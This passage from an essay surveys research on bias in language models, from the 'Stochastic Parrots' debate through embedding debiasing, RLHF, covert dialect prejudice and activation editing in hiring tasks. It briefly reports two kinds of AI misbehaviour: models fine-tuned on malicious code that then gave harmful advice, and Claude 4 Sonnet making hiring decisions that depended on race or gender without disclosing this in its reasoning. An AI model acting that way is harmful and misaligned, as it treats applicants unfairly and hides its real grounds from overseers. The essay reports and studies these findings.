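Goldberg's second objection, a political one, was that Bender and colleagues had assumed, without saying so, that a model should reflect the world as it ought to be rather than language as people use it. A model trained on text without slurs can't flag them, and a historian who uses a model to study old texts wants it to reflect the prejudices in those texts. Goldberg would often prefer to block bad output in the finished application rather than change the model.

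Several readers replied that Bender and colleagues were listing risks, not prescribing how every model should behave. The next day, Goldberg added a note saying that people who read the paper that way probably agreed with most of what he had said. One reader, signing as DeNeutoy, also questioned whether a model trained on web text reflects how people use language, since the web is a skewed sample and a model may exaggerate its patterns. A program can exaggerate a pattern just by always writing the most likely word. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times in ten in its training text, it will write "she" every time.

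Resnik's definition of harmful bias covers only choices that rest on forbidden information, so it can accommodate Goldberg's historian. A model that recognizes a slur in order to flag it is not making such a choice.

### What better data could do

Bender and colleagues want developers to choose what goes into a training set, instead of taking everything and then removing the worst. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as the budget lets developers document. Developers who don't do this end up with what the paper calls "documentation debt", a dataset that they didn't document when they collected it and that is now too large to document.

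C4 contains 745 gigabytes of text, or about 124 billion words at six bytes a word. A person who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 4,000 years to read it, and about 90 years to read BERT's 16 gigabytes. Developers can document a corpus without reading every word, because samples and automatic counts reveal a lot. Still, those who followed the advice strictly would probably have to give up much of the scale that has made language models so capable.

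Mitchell (2024) continued to argue for this kind of work in *Oversight of AI*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that included data curation and measurement in a discussion of gaps in the industry's approach.

Resnik's position is closer to that of "Stochastic Parrots" than his paper's title suggests. His argument assumes, as he acknowledges, that pre-training uses a huge, unsystematic sample of human text, which is the practice Bender and colleagues want to end. If developers took their advice, Resnik would no longer be committed to saying that harmful bias is inevitable.

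Curation should help most with false associations, such as the link between some groups and the word "thug". Editors can leave out text that slanders people and add text in which those people describe themselves. Curation would do less about accurate generalizations. Even a corpus written entirely by fair-minded people would show that most nurses are women, unless the writers avoided the subject or the editors changed the proportions.

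The parrot image makes curation look easier than it is because it leaves out generalization. If a model could only repeat sequences it had seen, developers could remove a stereotype by deleting the passages that express it. But a model that learns indirect links, as Resnik describes, can still associate nurses with "she" after developers delete every passage in which "nurse" appears near "she". The remaining text may mention nurses called Emily and elsewhere refer to people called Emily as "she".

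### Who should act

Bender and colleagues address researchers first. They recommend the "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They also want developers to consult the people a system will affect before building it. They mention regulation only as a question for the future.

Resnik is less confident about what researchers can do alone. Training a leading model costs so much that a few companies control the underlying models, and he sees no guarantee that they would adopt what academics learn from smaller, open ones. He wants the companies to talk seriously with people who study language and society.

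An argument that bias is inevitable could give those companies an excuse. Gebru, who used to lead work on AI ethics at Google, warned against a related excuse in an October 2026 interview with The Paper, a Chinese news site. According to the headline of 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), she warned against letting "models out of control" become a reason to absolve companies. She was not talking about Resnik, and his argument does not absolve them. He holds that bias follows from a certain design, and that companies chose both the design and how quickly to release it.

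### The parrot image in 2026

In *🎯🦜* (2026), a close reading of the parrot passage, Eryk Salvaggio calls the parrot an "increasingly contested analogy". The usual complaint is that it understates what models can do, and there is now good evidence that it does. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The models cannot have copied the proof from their training data, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

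"Haphazardly stitching together" is a poor description of how a system arrives at such a proof. Almost any proof by a human mathematician also consists of symbols the mathematician had seen before, so applying the description on that basis would not distinguish the models' proofs from human ones.

The proof does not refute the whole passage. Bender and colleagues were describing systems trained only to predict text, and developers now add other kinds of training. The proof also does not refute the claim about meaning, at least as Bender and Koller define meaning, because a system can produce a correct proof without intending to communicate.

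Recent defences of "Stochastic Parrots" by its authors put more weight on the reader's mistake than on the mechanism. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, calls the inference from fluent language to intelligence "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". It is an error, and the 2021 paper does warn against it. But the case for OpenAI's mathematical models does not depend on fluency. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the proof of the conjecture step by step, so its correctness does not depend on a reader's impression.

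In a June 2026 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, Bender said that "stochastic parrots" was never a label for all AI, only for language models that generate text, and that she did not mean it as an insult, according to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*. This fits her view of "AI" as a marketing term. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, complains that it lumps together programs that predict protein shapes, chess programs and machines that generate synthetic text. The narrower scope is a good answer to people who call every AI system a parrot, but it doesn't resolve the case of theorem-proving systems built on language models.

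In *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview on the history of the parrot metaphor, Bender, Costello and colleagues discuss how careless metaphors, and talk of machines as if they were people, can hide harms. Resnik complained in 2024 that the parrot metaphor had itself misled people.

The claims about bias in "Stochastic Parrots" hardly depend on the parrot metaphor. Bender and colleagues make their case about unrepresentative data, filtering and outdated norms before they introduce the metaphor, and that case would stand without it. Their account of how stereotypes spread does require readers to trust machine-written text, but readers may trust a capable system even more than one that only parrots text. Bias can also affect decisions such as the screening of job applications without anyone reading the output.

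If models do generalize, Bender and colleagues have more reason to worry about bias. A system that can find a proof nobody has written down may also infer a stereotype that isn't in its training text.

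## Whether bias can be removed or only hidden

Developers can't delete a stereotype the model inferred from the training text, because no passage states it. They have to change the model instead, and then it is hard to tell whether they have removed the bias or only hidden it. Researchers had already run into this problem with word embeddings.

### Word embeddings

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, whose 2017 study Resnik quotes, found that embeddings placed women's names closer to words about family and the arts, and men's names closer to words about careers and science. Occupations that the embeddings linked more strongly with women also tended to have more women working in them.

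A year earlier, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown that embeddings trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They also proposed a remedy. They found a "gender direction" *g*, roughly the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she", and subtracted it from each word *w* that isn't gendered by definition:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here *g* has length 1, and *w* · *g* measures how far the word leans towards "he" or "she". After the subtraction, "nurse" leans neither way.

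Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested this method and one by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, which trains embeddings to keep most of the gender information in a single number that users can discard. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before debiasing and had an algorithm sort the 1,000 debiased embeddings into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others, of which guessing would get half right.

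| Method | Test | Ordinary embeddings | Debiased embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Classifier recovers original gender | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Clusters match original gender | 100% | 85.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Classifier recovers original gender | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The subtraction moves each word along one direction but hardly changes which words are close to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens CVs could learn from such clusters to prefer men without using an explicitly gendered word.

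These tests used the most strongly gendered words, whose bias is the easiest to recover. They still show that both methods left most of the bias recoverable, but not that every method must fail. Gonen and Goldberg helped develop a more thorough method in 2020, and in 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues proved that an edit can prevent any linear classifier from recovering an attribute. The classifier in the 2019 tests was not linear, so their proof would not cover it.

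### Resnik's case against RLHF

Resnik does not cite Gonen and Goldberg, but he reaches a similar conclusion about RLHF. Part of his case is that developers ask raters to mark down offensive output, for instance, but people disagree about what is offensive. Words that are acceptable among members of a marginalized group may be insulting in public. The ratings also go out of date as norms change.

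The rest of his case concerns the training. Developers use the ratings to build a scoring system that imitates the raters, then adjust the model to maximize

expected score − β · D( P_new ‖ P_old )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adjusted model's outputs and the original's, and β sets the price of moving away from the original. Without the penalty, the model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Resnik argues that developers therefore can't push hard against the harmful structure without risking the useful structure.

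The KL penalty is probably less of an obstacle than Resnik suggests. Suppose a model favours "she" over "he" by nine to one after "the nurse said that". The penalty for moving it to even odds is 0.51β, which the reward can outweigh if raters object strongly enough. But raters judge answers one or two at a time, and a single story about a female nurse gives them nothing to object to. They can't see the bias because it lies in the proportions across many answers.

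Resnik also complains that developers have little idea what the training does inside the model. He cites an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write malicious code. The models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband.

He compares debiasing to squeezing a balloon. The pressure is indirect and imprecise, and a bulge pushed in at one place comes out at another. The comparison implies that bias survives where developers don't try to reduce it, and that reducing it in one place makes it worse elsewhere. These two claims need separate evidence.

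### Bias that ordinary tests miss

There is good evidence that bias can remain in language models while hidden. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models for racism without mentioning race. Their paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, was published in *Nature* that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave 12 versions of five language models tweets in African American English and in standardized American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, such as one tweet that began "I be so happy" and another that began "I am so happy". They then compared the probabilities that the models gave to various descriptions of the writer.

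The models linked African American English with words such as "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standardized English. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they preferred a death sentence to life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standardized English.

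Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They scored the words each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When dialect was the only clue to race, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference small enough to be chance. Resnik cites this study, along with a survey, as evidence that attempts to remove bias can amplify it. The comparison supports a weaker claim, that feedback made overt stereotypes more positive but changed covert ones little, if at all. Larger models did show more dialect prejudice than smaller ones, but that is an effect of size, not of debiasing.

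The newest model in the study was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025 under a new title) found a similar split in GPT-4. The model showed no bias on three standard benchmarks but did on a test adapted from psychology that looks at associations between words instead of stated opinions. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), the test results also predict the decisions that models make, which matters because an association between words harms nobody by itself.

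*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used a word-association test in medical settings, where a score of zero means no bias. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and ChatGPT-4o 0.45, while a small Qwen3 model scored 0.22. The gap might mean more capable models learn stereotypes more thoroughly, as Resnik would expect, or just that the small model is worse at the task and answers more randomly.

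Hidden bias may also persist because few people have tried to remove it. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), describes research on reducing it as still limited. Training after pre-training clearly changes some behaviour. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models with only pre-training favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of those with further training did. Like the benchmarks that GPT-4 passed, though, this test covers only what models write openly.

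Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied whether a model's biases carry over when people give it a task. In their main test, a model had to decide which of two workers a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much the model's choices changed between "he" and "she". These changes when the model continued a text correlated at 0.94 or more with the changes when it answered a multiple-choice question.

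But a high correlation shows only that the same occupations lean the same way, and the size of the lean can still shrink. In Llama 3 70B, the correlation stayed high when the researchers posed a question, but the average gap between "he" and "she" fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points. One debiasing prompt cut the gap in the smaller Llama 3 8B from about 27 points to 5.7, but the original pattern remained strong in the other models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of how to respond to requests, produced results closer to what Resnik predicts. In a Mistral model, it reduced the average gap only from 40.9 to 34.1 points and barely changed the pattern.

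### Bias entangled with useful knowledge

The claim that targeting one kind of bias makes others worse has weaker support. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing techniques to ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession), and the researchers measured all four. The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, and the other scores got significantly worse in 31.5%.

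These scores do not measure bias alone. The formula is

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where S is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, and coherence is the percentage in which it prefers a sensible continuation to an irrelevant one. Take a model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60, which scores 72. If debiasing brings S down to 55 and coherence down to 80, the score is still 72, although the model is now only half as far from neutral. So the 31.5% includes cases where the model became less coherent without becoming more prejudiced.

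Sometimes an untargeted bias also fell along with the targeted one. These experiments give no sign that the total amount of bias is fixed. The smaller models generally lost more coherence, so the damage may be less in the much larger models that people mostly use. Chand and colleagues also acknowledge criticism of StereoSet, the benchmark they used, including doubts about whether all its stereotypes are harmful. It had only 78 examples about religion.

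Models may store related concepts in overlapping ways. Research on gender has tested this idea by comparing stereotypes with what researchers call factual gender. A good edit would remove the stereotyped link between "nurse" and "she" but keep the link between "woman" and "she", which is true by definition.

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B that produce stereotyped and factual gender associations. They call the two "severely entangled". In Llama, the components used to infer gender from a stereotype were also enough to reproduce the model's behaviour when it inferred gender from a pronoun. Switching off the neurons most responsible for stereotypes made the models much worse at identifying factual gender, and some bias benchmarks did not detect this loss.

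This is consistent with Resnik's claim that models do not separate definitions from generalizations, but some overlap is to be expected even in a model that does separate them. A model may use the same mechanism to produce "she" whether it infers that someone is female from the word "sister" or from the word "nurse". It could still treat the two inferences differently in earlier steps.

Other researchers have tried to remove gender bias while keeping factual gender. *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) proposed a way to do this. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) builds on the 2023 method by Belrose and colleagues. The newer method identifies the dimensions in a model's layers that correlate with gender stereotypes, and erases them unless they mostly carry factual gender.

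They measured the edit's effect by estimating how much a word's stereotypical gender and its factual gender each influence the model's preference for "he" over "she". In Llama 2 13B, the influence of stereotypical gender fell by about half, from 0.244 to 0.119, while that of factual gender fell by about a third, from 0.322 to 0.206. People had to supply the distinction, by labelling 219 professions as stereotypically male or female and listing pairs such as "king" and "queen", but the larger drop for stereotypes would have been difficult to achieve if the model represented both kinds of gender in the same way.

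The edit also erased about 99% of the stereotype signal in the layers it changed, by the method's own measure, but only halved the effect on pronouns. As with word embeddings, removing a bias by one definition left much of it in place by another.

### Editing models that make hiring decisions

The best evidence against Resnik's pessimism comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models whether to interview job applicants, and changed names and other details to suggest a different race or gender. In a simple version of the task, an instruction to avoid discrimination nearly eliminated bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12% despite the same anti-discrimination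 instructions.

The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Neither preference matches the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues or Bolukbasi and colleagues found. Karvonen and Marks suspected that company descriptions praising diversity were responsible, but the bias persisted after they removed that language. They did not establish the cause. Later training may have overcorrected for prejudice in the text, which would fit the balloon comparison well. The bias is still harmful by Resnik's definition, because the decision depends on race or gender, but his account of how models absorb prejudice from text doesn't explain its direction.

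The bias also did not appear in the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but it never mentioned either in its written reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models while they were running. Their method resembles the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word embeddings. They found a direction *u* for race and another for gender, and at every layer changed the model's internal state *v* to

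v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The edit moves every applicant to that midpoint instead of to zero. It reduced the difference in interview rates to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. It even worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, although the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples. The cost was a loss of between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

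A classifier might still recover race from the edited models, as it recovered gender from the debiased embeddings. But if race no longer affects who gets an interview, the harmful bias in that decision is gone by Resnik's definition, even if the associations remain. Karvonen and Marks say they are not trying to erase those associations. Their results don't quite show that race has no effect, because they compare average interview rates. If race helped some Black applicants and hurt others equally, the averages would still match.

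The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have, and someone has to name the attribute in advance. The study covered only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female). An employer could probably add age or religion, but not a prejudice that nobody has thought of, such as prejudice against a dialect before Hofmann and colleagues tested for it.

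### Fairness for every use at once

It is easier to decide which information should be forbidden to a hiring system than to a general-purpose model. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that the usual technical definitions of fairness either don't extend to general-purpose models or become unmanageable, because these models serve so many groups of people and so many purposes.

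A hiring system, for example, shouldn't use gender, but a translator into German needs it to choose between "Arzt" and "Ärztin", the words for a male and a female doctor. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that a model also needs gender to name the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. An edit like Karvonen and Marks's could therefore be right for hiring but wrong for translation in the same model.

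Better debiasing methods would not solve this problem, because the difficulty is deciding what to remove. The problem also differs from the one Resnik describes. Even if a model perfectly distinguished definitions, harmless generalizations and prejudices, which information it should not use would still depend on what its user was doing. But the argument is about fairness in every use at once. Companies that deploy a model for a single purpose can still set a standard for that purpose and test whether the model meets it.

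### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Resnik admits that almost all the evidence of harm comes from artificial tests. He notes that even Hofmann and colleagues, on whom he relies heavily, write of the "potential" for harm and of "hypothetical decisions". He lists some real harms from chatbots, including fake legal citations and encouragement of eating disorders, but concedes that these may not strictly be examples of bias.

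The tests also don't closely resemble real use. No court would convict someone based on a single tweet, and the hiring scenarios of Karvonen and Marks typically had no detailed job description. A field study would have to follow real applicants through a system that an employer uses, and compare the outcomes with those under the recruiters it replaced.

Laboratory tests may exaggerate harm by removing everything else that would influence a decision, but they can also understate it. The simple hiring test made models look fairer than they were under more realistic conditions. Adding a company's name, location and culture raised one Mistral model's gap in interview rates from 2% to 11%.
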